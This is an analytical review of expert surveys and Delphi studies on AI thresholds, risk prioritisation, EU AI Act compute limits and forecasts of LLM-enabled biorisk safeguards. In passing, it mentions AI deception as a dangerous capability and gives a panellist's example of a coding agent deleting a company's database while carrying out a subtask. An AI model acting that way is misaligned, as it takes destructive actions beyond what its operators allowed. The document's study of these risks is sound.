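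Only three participants thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and only four strongly opposed them. Twenty-six said they should complement other thresholds. The executive summary's statement that participants were "divided" on compute is true but easy to misread, because most of those who wrote about it took a middle position and differed on how much weight to give it. The counts only show which points people thought to mention, so someone who didn't write about developers gaming a compute threshold may still worry about it. At least three people took part in both the consultation and the survey.

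Responses to the statement on open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, had another of the widest spreads (0.945). The statement was that these models should have "separate thresholds", without specifying whether the thresholds should be stricter or looser. Someone who wants stricter limits because a developer can't recall a model after release could agree with it, and so could someone who wants looser limits to protect open research. Two people who disagree with it could also want very different rules. Experts therefore differ on whether to treat open-weight models separately, but their answers don't show how tightly they want to regulate them.

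### When to stop

Four statements concerned pausing development, and support rose as they became more specific about the reason.

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should be used to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and they cannot put adequate safeguards in place | 0.83 |
| Red lines should be used to decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |
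| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

The first statement was the second most divisive in the survey (a standard deviation of 0.958). Some of that division may come from the definition of a capability threshold, which specifies the safeguards a dangerous ability requires. The obvious response to passing a threshold is therefore to add those safeguards, and respondents strongly supported doing so (1.23). A pause makes sense mainly when the safeguards don't exist yet. The second statement, which includes that condition, scored higher.

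The definition also helps to explain the high score for red lines. A red line is an ability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, so anyone who accepts that definition can hardly want development to continue unchanged. It is harder to decide which abilities should count as red lines, and none of the statements named one.

Respondents thought that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22), and that companies should examine a model further if it exceeds one (1.49). But they were neutral on average (0.00) about a binding rule that would automatically bar a model from deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold.

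The average of zero is hard to interpret because the statement was worded negatively and included a reason: since methods of estimating risk are unreliable, a risk threshold should *not* be part of a strict decision rule. People who agreed were against the strict rule, but those who disagreed may have either thought the methods good enough or wanted a strict rule despite bad methods. The second seems more common, since respondents widely accepted that the lack of reliable methods is a problem (1.23). The average also doesn't show whether respondents were evenly split or mostly neutral.

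The contrast may well arise because experts are more willing to stop a project over an observed ability than over an estimated probability. However, the difference in reliability between the two is smaller than it seems. Respondents were almost equally concerned about the limitations of the tests that measure abilities (1.21), and a company would need such tests to know whether its model had crossed a red line. Some of the extra support for red lines probably comes from the word "unacceptable".

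### The private-sector gap

Schuett and colleagues also compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else. These are the five differences they report.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| There should be separate thresholds for open models | −0.417 | 0.515 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body if a model passes a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
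| The limitations of model tests make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

The two groups were on opposite sides of neutral on compute thresholds and open models. Both favoured notifying a public body, but the private sector's support was much weaker. Lab staff in GovAI's 2023 survey were similarly lukewarm about notifying governments. The gap could reflect the private sector's commercial interests or its better knowledge of how such rules work in practice, and these averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

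They also come from very few people. About 25 of the 116 people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, but the comparison seems to use only some of them. Every private-sector average in the table is a whole number of twelfths, and every average for the other group is a whole number of thirty-thirds, as one would expect if the groups had 12 and 33 people. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by a third of a point.

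The estimates are imprecise because the groups are small. The confidence interval for the gap on open models runs from 0.4 to 1.45, so the true difference could be modest or very large. The survey also compared responses to 98 statements and reported the ones that stood out, which tends to exaggerate the gaps. Chance differences on individual statements are unlikely to explain all of these gaps, because the intervals are well clear of zero. But the same people probably answered every statement in the table, so a group of a dozen people with slightly unusual views could have produced several gaps at once.

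"Private sector" also covers more than the companies that build the most advanced models. The respondents who agreed to be named include staff from Google, Microsoft and IBM, but also from the accountancy firm PwC and several small AI companies. Four Microsoft employees share one entry on the list, so they appear to have replied jointly. According to the paper, participants do not necessarily represent their organisations.

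### Questions that assumed thresholds

The paper calls its results "suggestive rather than authoritative". It mentions the small sample, the optional questions, the imbalance between private-sector and other respondents, and terms that people may have understood differently. "Future-proof", for example, was one of the most popular qualities for a threshold (1.47). The questionnaire defined it as being updated periodically, but a reader could easily take it to mean never needing an update.

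The survey's most important limitation for policy is that it had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea. The paper acknowledges that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that the statements about compute and capabilities may have implied that thresholds should concern properties of the model. An expert who thinks regulators should focus on how people use AI, and not on the models, could still agree that any threshold should be enforceable, verifiable and justified, and so contribute to the high scores. Some participants questioned in their written comments whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and four said that the format did not suit people who disagreed with its assumptions.

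Sceptics may also have been more likely to quit the survey partway through. Fifty people, almost a third of participants, did not finish it. If most of them disliked the premise, the averages for later questions, including those on pausing and notification, would be too high. The paper doesn't compare the people who left with those who stayed. Jonas Schuett, who led the project, had also co-written a paper on how to use risk thresholds for AI, and the team drew on partners' papers about thresholds when preparing the survey. This background gave the team expertise, but it may have made them more likely to overlook the basic objection.

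The survey is more specific than its 2023 predecessor about what kind of threshold to use and who should set it, but not about how high it should be. None of the 98 statements specifies a number of operations, a level of ability or a probability of harm, so the answers would be of little help to a legislator choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

### The EU's number

That choice matters now in the EU, where the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a limit ten times higher. The EU uses its threshold roughly as the respondents preferred, to identify models for closer attention. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact.

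Keeping the number up to date has been harder. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who took part in both the survey and the consultation, also supported a revision and a way for developers to contest the classification.

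LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were about to exceed it.

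Passing the threshold now has more serious consequences. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

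## Two Delphi studies of AI risk and governance

In the surveys on safety measures and thresholds, each expert answered once, without seeing anyone else's answers. A Delphi study lets experts respond to one another, which could reveal why they disagree or simply make them disagree less.

### What each expert did

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks could do within five years. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The researchers came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing.

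Round 1 took place in September 2025. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for "pragmatic mitigations". They also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy and seven kinds of actor (AI developers, users and regulators, for example) to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

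In October the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings and anonymous comments explaining them, and could then revise their own ratings. In November they did the same with the October results. A summary appeared above the full comments, and a language model wrote it for at least some questions. The form already contained each expert's previous answers, so anyone who didn't change an answer kept their old rating. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

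Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine (4%) at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the people it held most responsible had little influence on the result. Many of the experts had volunteered through a public form or been recruited through the researchers' professional networks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry about AI more than other experts do.

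### The chance of catastrophe

The table gives the panel's average estimate of the chance that each risk causes a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% |
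| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, making five such risks. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, so that estimate is among the least reliable. The estimated chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% for every risk. The percentages can't be added because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could fall under both of the first two rows.

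Catastrophic harm was the top level of a scale that covered ten areas of life. Harm at this level could be more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad.

The financial limit is much easier to reach than the others. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society was flourishing. In other comments, experts treated the limit as $20 billion a year and argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams already cost more than that. Anyone who believes this should put nearly all of their points on catastrophe. Ten such people among the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks could account for up to 12 of the 21 percentage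 points.

The 21% is therefore not the panel's estimate of the chance that AI weapons and cyberattacks kill a million people. It is also not directly comparable with the much lower figures from the XPT forecasting tournament (0.01–0.35% by 2030), which defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

It is also unclear how much of the harm would happen without AI. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. A panellist similarly asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what people would have suffered without AI. If criminals would steal the money anyway, a high probability of AI-enabled losses doesn't show that people would be much safer without AI.

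The averages also hide much disagreement. Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' distributions and found substantial probability on both middling and catastrophic harm, which they interpreted as uncertainty about how bad the harm would be. But disagreement between experts could produce the same pattern, and Saeri and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that the experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as dangerous capabilities. Because each expert gave a whole distribution, the data should allow researchers to separate disagreement from uncertainty, but the paper does not do so.

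Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes a more modest reading from Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders. He said experts think these harms deserve attention now, but the team was not claiming that the harms will definitely happen.

### Mitigations that nobody specified

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different packages of policies. For an official choosing between risk controls, this is the study's main weakness. The survey described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence, as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI" by organisations and governments. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know.

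The written comments suggest that the experts had different mitigations in mind. One assumed that governments would control access to computing power and require tests before deployment. Another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic security. A third, writing about the centralisation of power, took pragmatic mitigations to be about safety and not competition, and noted that antitrust action is slow. A fourth objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in nuclear power. Some variation is natural because different risks need different remedies, but these experts also differed on how far governments would go. An estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore come from an expert who doubted that strong rules would work or from one who assumed weak rules.

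"Business as usual" was also ambiguous. In this scenario, existing practices would continue without additional measures specific to AI. In September 2025 the EU had passed its AI Act, but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so an expert could reasonably have counted that enforcement under either scenario.

Mitigations reduced the average severity rating of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, a surprisingly narrow range for problems as different as data-centre pollution and AI-designed weapons. Experts may expect a moderate effort to achieve moderate results everywhere. But people are also inclined to give a lower number when asked the second time, and they may have marked each risk down by a customary amount. One panellist noticed that the shift for overreliance on AI was about five percentage points, and wondered how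 much of it was a bias towards round numbers.

The chance of catastrophe fell more unevenly, by over half for competitive dynamics but by about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a larger fall could mean a risk is easier to reduce, work on it is already under way, or it had further to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit competitive dynamics, which started lower than dangerous capabilities and still fell by as many percentage points. Perhaps experts think coordination is an effective way to ease a race. One argued that developers could do this by setting up a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another.

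The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues has the opposite gap. It named its measures but did not ask how much harm each would prevent. A forecast of how much harm a named safeguard would prevent can fill both gaps.

MIT's summary nonetheless concludes that AI needs stronger controls, enforceable rules and more international coordination, noting that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It presents these conclusions as implications that "experts point to", but they are the researchers' inferences, because the survey didn't ask experts to choose between policies. The ratings do support the view that experts consider modest efforts insufficient, but they are much less useful for deciding what to add. The paper itself recommends a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations would be.

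### When a panel counts as agreeing

Saeri and colleagues considered the panel to have reached consensus on vulnerability or responsibility when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median (the middle rating when all are in order). They did not apply this rule to the estimates of harm, where each answer was a distribution rather than a single rating.

Among the ratings of how vulnerable each kind of actor was, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is most vulnerable but disagree about the cases in between.

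Some of this difference may come from the scale. "Extremely vulnerable" is 5, the highest rating, so experts who disagree with a median of 5 can only go lower, while those who disagree with a median of 3 can go in either direction. For example, imagine that experts' underlying opinions about two actors follow bell curves centred on 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of one point. If each expert picks the nearest available rating, about 87% are within one point of the median for the first actor, which fails the rule, and about 93% for the second, which passes. The experts disagree equally about both actors, but anyone who would have given the second a 6 or a 7 has to choose 5.

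A median of 5 also means that at least half of the experts chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur even when the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

The paper is inconsistent about a further condition that would make the difference larger. In the methods section, the condition is that more than 60% of experts must choose the median itself, but the threshold is more than 50% in a supplementary file, and the condition is missing from the figure captions. If 30% of experts choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, every rating is within one point of the median, but the panel meets neither version of the condition. With a median of 5, the 50% version is met almost automatically.

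The experts also showed little agreement on priorities when asked a simpler question. All of them picked up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual and those about responsibility are mostly about values. The comments show that some disagreements arose from how panellists interpreted the question. One panellist said that regulators can't be vulnerable to a failure of governance, because they are the ones who failed. Another rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for crimes. That expert may well want strict regulation, but would be counted as assigning regulators little responsibility.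 The survey's definition of responsibility made such confusion more likely because it combined how far an actor ought to act, how able it is to act and how far it causes the harm.

### Whether the rounds changed minds

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far answers moved between rounds, so the 81% figure could reflect agreement that discussion produced or agreement that already existed in September, before anyone had read a comment. They say the method reduces "artificial disagreement" from misunderstood definitions and protects people from pressure to conform. Both claims are plausible, but the published results don't test them.

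The supplementary comments show that some experts changed their answers. One agreed with others' comments and raised their rating of education's vulnerability from minimal to high after considering how many AI tools schools now use. An expert on overreliance moved away from the group, raising several ratings because they thought the panel was underestimating the danger. Another rated every actor at least highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers chose the published excerpts partly for their clarity and distinct reasoning, so the excerpts can't show how many experts changed their ratings or in which direction.

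The rounds brought out reasons that the ratings alone would not have shown. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, a summary included some experts' view that AI has no goals at all. One panellist replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a subtask is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense, whether or not it wants anything. The two sides may have disagreed about the meaning of "goal" as much as about the danger.

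Histograms of the panel's ratings may pull people towards the majority, while pre-filled answers discourage them from changing their ratings, because keeping an old one takes no effort. To test the effect of the discussion, researchers would need to compare the same people's ratings in the first and last rounds, and include a second group that answered the same questions again without seeing anyone else's views. Without the second group, they couldn't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of having longer to think.

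### A Delphi study that looked for tensions

A policy Delphi aims to map disagreement about a policy rather than settle it. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used one to study European AI governance for Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank. They invited 203 experts and received 22 responses in the first round, in April and May 2024, and 19 in the second, which ended in June. Only 12 people took part in both rounds, so the study had 29 participants in total. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. Two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second.

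In the second round, participants answered new questions about more concrete policies. They saw references to the first round's general findings but not the full results, and they weren't asked to revise any answers, partly because new participants had joined. The study therefore can't show whether discussion changes minds, and it was closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi study.

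Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how likely and how desirable some developments were, on scales from 1 to 5. This was the study's most useful feature, because if they had asked only whether governments should pursue a treaty, some people might have said no just because they thought it hopeless. Strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade scored 4.38 for desirability but 2.91 for probability. New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions about AI scored 4.14 and 2.82. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap".

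The experts agreed on some policies. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself, although a panel with more people from companies might have answered differently. Of six options for keeping the AI Act up to date, the experts rated giving regulators enough resources to enforce it highest (4.44). Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision before they comply fully with the law, came last (3.39).

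The table shows some of the statements with the widest spread of answers. It leaves out the ranking questions and one question that the researchers discarded because people had interpreted it in different ways.

| Proposal | What experts rated | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scientific body for AI, like the UN's climate panel or CERN | Importance | 3.42 | 1.57 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI in the AI Act | Importance | 3.61 | 1.38 |
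| International agreements and treaties | Importance | 3.58 | 1.30 |
| A network of AI safety institutes | Importance | 3.37 | 1.30 |
| Making the safety of frontier AI the main focus of international cooperation | Agreement | 2.68 | 1.29 |
| Regulating chips and computing power, not just uses of AI | Agreement | 3.53 | 1.17 |

Disagreement on several of these proposals was wider than on any statement in GovAI's 2023 survey, which used an equally long scale. With 19 respondents, though, a few people can considerably change the measured disagreement. One reason for the wider disagreement may be that these proposals are more concrete than many of the GovAI statements.

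The most disputed item combined two quite different models: the UN's climate panel, which reviews research for governments, and CERN, a physics laboratory that does its own research. An expert who wanted Europe to spend €100 billion on a public AI laboratory and one who wanted a committee to write reports could both have rated the item highly, while an expert who liked only one of the ideas had no clear way to rate it.

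Ojanen and colleagues also describe the experts as divided on whether companies will apply the EU's rules worldwide. But the mean response was nearly neutral and the standard deviation was only 0.83, so many of the experts probably had no strong view.

A question that asked experts to rank five priorities for AI governance had the reverse problem. Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first on average, and the paper presents this as part of a consensus on priorities. But the middle half of the answers ran from first place to last, so roughly a quarter or more of the experts ranked it first and a similar share ranked it last. Some may have misread the scale, because 1 was the best score on this question and the worst on most of the others, but either way the answers don't show a consensus.

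Experts gave similar scores for how serious the risks of AI are, but their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harms to society and others of a long-term threat to human survival. One respondent called the language of safety "partly reductive" but accepted that it might be the framework that makes international cooperation possible.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policy Delphi is "uniquely suited" to a field as uncertain and fast-moving as AI governance. They also report more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected, and say that the comments were especially valuable on the more controversial questions. The evidence supports these observations better than the claim that the method is uniquely suited to the field. They did not run a conventional Delphi study on the same questions for comparison, and since their respondents never revised an answer,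 a one-off survey with space for comments might have revealed much the same disagreements.

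## Forecasts of how far safeguards cut biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) examined whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help somebody cause an epidemic. Unlike Uuk and colleagues and the MIT Delphi study, they asked how far a named safeguard would reduce a risk.

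The respondents were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees may well worry about the subject more than most biologists do.

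Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also made conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of an event if a stated condition holds. Some conditions described what AI could do, and others added safeguards.

### Two scenarios behind one headline

| Assumed situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added condition (baseline) | 0.3% |
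| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means one every 67 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows that the 0.4% risk with safeguards belongs to the influenza scenario. The safeguards therefore account for a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, or about two-thirds. In July 2025, TIME instead presented the figures as a single chain, in which AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% and safeguards bring it back down to 0.4%.

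The median forecast was slightly higher for a model doing well on a test (1.5%) than for one enabling half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%). This is odd, because doing well on a test seems a much smaller step towards an epidemic. Experts may have assumed that a model as good as top virologists would have other dangerous abilities too. They may also have chosen a number that felt several times worse than the present, without paying much attention to the exact condition. Some of the other capabilities in the study raised the median by a similar amount.

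### What each safeguard contributes

The 0.4% forecast assumes two sets of safeguards. In the first, frontier models have to stay proprietary, so nobody outside the company can download them, and companies protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In the second, major economies require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

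The headline figure is for both packages together, so it doesn't show how much each would achieve alone. If they were equally effective and worked independently, either one would cut the risk by about 43%, to roughly 0.7%. But the split could be very uneven, and a legislator would need to know how uneven. If screening alone brought the risk down to 0.5%, a ban on open-weight models would add little safety and seriously hinder researchers who use them. If screening alone only brought it down to 1.1%, most of the reduction would come from the ban. The effects within the first package can't be separated either, because it combines closed weights with jailbreak protection.

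The safeguards might leave more of the risk that AI adds than a return to 0.4% suggests. Screening would also stop some people who never use AI, which could lower the risk without AI below the original 0.3%. AI would then account for more than 0.1 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%.

The benefit of a screening law also depends on how many companies already screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the US had no universal screening requirement, although recipients of federal research money had to buy from companies that screen. It also reports that experts estimated 20% of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened. A law would mainly affect that fifth, plus any orders that companies currently screen badly. People with differing views on AI support such a law, including the signatories of the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter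 *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, who describe their views on AI policy as wide-ranging.

### What a forecast adds to an agreement score

A government can use a forecast, unlike an agreement score, to estimate how much a safeguard would help. Lowering the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000). The government can weigh that benefit against the price of screening and the loss of open models, and people who reject the estimate can say which number they would change.

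The forecasts also keep facts apart from values, since nobody had to say whether governments should adopt the safeguards.

The medians alone don't show how much a typical expert thinks the safeguards would help. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1.25% and 3% without safeguards, and at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.1% with them. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, although two of the three expect a reduction of at most 0.1 percentage points. Real answers are unlikely to be this extreme, but a policymaker should want to see each expert's own reduction as well as the group medians.

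An expert's forecast of the risk if a safeguard is in force may also reflect factors other than the safeguard's effect. If every major economy had passed a screening law, governments would probably be taking biological threats seriously, and they might have improved disease surveillance and police work as well. An expert who pictured that world might lower their forecast partly for those reasons. Another might imagine that governments had acted only after a frightening attack, and raise their forecast.

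### The range of opinion

The medians don't show how widely forecasters disagree about the baseline risk. When the institute put a similar question to 77 other forecasters and experts later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Someone at the bottom of that range and someone at the top could agree that a safeguard would halve the risk and still disagree about whether it is worth adopting. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, halving a 0.005% annual risk would save an average of 2.5 lives a year, while halving a 1% risk would save 500.

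A smaller exercise shows that this is partly real disagreement, not just uncertainty. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review his estimates of a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. For each input, the reviewers gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The typical reviewer was still very unsure, and the group's range for the yearly chance of such an epidemic ran from 0.01% to 1%.

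The reviewers' median estimate (0.1% a year) was close to Righetti's own (0.15%), but this is weak support for his estimate because they had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that giving people more information risks anchoring them to it.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the 2025 study, but not in an earlier tournament, the XPT. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. The gap was much smaller for a catastrophe short of extinction (3% against 0.8%). The two groups may therefore disagree mostly about the worst outcomes, which the 2025 study did not cover.

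### Why nobody can score the forecasts

What happens in 2028 will show almost nothing about who was right. A year without an epidemic is very likely whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, so it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 0.997 / 0.985, or about 1.012. It would take roughly 190 such years in a row to favour it by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by only five to one, and only if people agreed that humans had caused it. There is still no such agreement about the origin of COVID-19.

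The forecasts about safeguards are even harder to check, because the ability and the laws they assume would both have to exist first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that because groups of experts differ, even the human estimates are an uncertain baseline for judging other methods.

Researchers can, however, test the same people on related questions that have answers.

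### An ability that experts expected after 2030

Respondents in the 2025 study forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median forecast was after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and by April, testing had shown that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team. Williams and colleagues carried out the comparison with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. They thought AI could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about biological threats, another ability covered by the study.

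The respondents were partly wrong about what AI could already do, not just about what it would do later. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first AI model to outscore human virologists to February 2024, ten months before the survey began. A later model, o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

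Forecasters can misjudge when a model will meet a condition and still be right about the risk that would follow. Because a model had now met the condition for the 1.5% forecast, TIME reported that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

That inference doesn't necessarily follow, because the respondents had imagined a model that was still years away and may have expected it to have many other abilities by then. On learning that an existing chatbot had passed, an expert could reasonably decide either that the risk was higher than they had thought or that the test was a poorer sign of danger. The later survey of 77 people took place after SecureBio had published its results, and its median was still 0.3%, far below 1.5%. This is only weak evidence against the inference, because the panel was different, its members may have expected safeguards to arrive by 2028, and the question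 also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

### A trial with a known result

A randomised controlled trial provided a more direct test of the later survey's respondents. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial to find out whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. It randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, some with their biosecurity safeguards switched off.

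*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

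The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the results.

| | Completed all core tasks, internet only | Completed all core tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
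| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts, although they also expected AI to help far more than it did. Biosecurity experts came second and virologists last. If the median virologist had been right, about 31 people with AI would have finished, but four did.

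The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do without AI, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The superforecasters differed from them on that point, but the two groups expected much the same benefit from AI. The virologists' median forecasts imply that it would add ten percentage points to the success rate, and the superforecasters' imply eight. The mistake matters for anyone choosing a panel, because virologists seem the obvious people to ask whether an amateur could make a virus.

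Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers to see how much depended on chance, the same ranking of the groups appeared more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive. All the respondents were also forecasting the same trial, and the virologists' forecasts could have proved more accurate in a second trial with easier tasks.

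Respondents had underestimated AI on the virology test and now overestimated its help in the laboratory, so the two measures are further apart than most people assumed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a similar contrast. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A safety rule triggered by a model's measured ability could therefore take effect at very different times depending on which kind of measurement it uses.

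### What the results changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. By then they knew the trial's result and had seen one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Respondents' forecasts fell by a third after they learned the trial's result, a modest change for people who had mostly been surprised. Their answers to a hypothetical question suggested a larger fall. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast for an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Respondents had expected about 27% to succeed in 2025 and then learned that only 5% had, so a fall of more than half would have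 been roughly in line with those answers.

There are good reasons to be cautious in applying the trial's result to these forecasts. The trial was about beginners and has little bearing on accidental laboratory leaks, which the outbreak question also covered. It also used models from mid-2025, while respondents were forecasting 2028.

Respondents' accuracy in predicting the trial made little difference to their outbreak forecasts. The 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, started with a median forecast of 0.18% and ended at 0.10%. Before the results, the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Disagreement about the overall risk must therefore come largely from other questions, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

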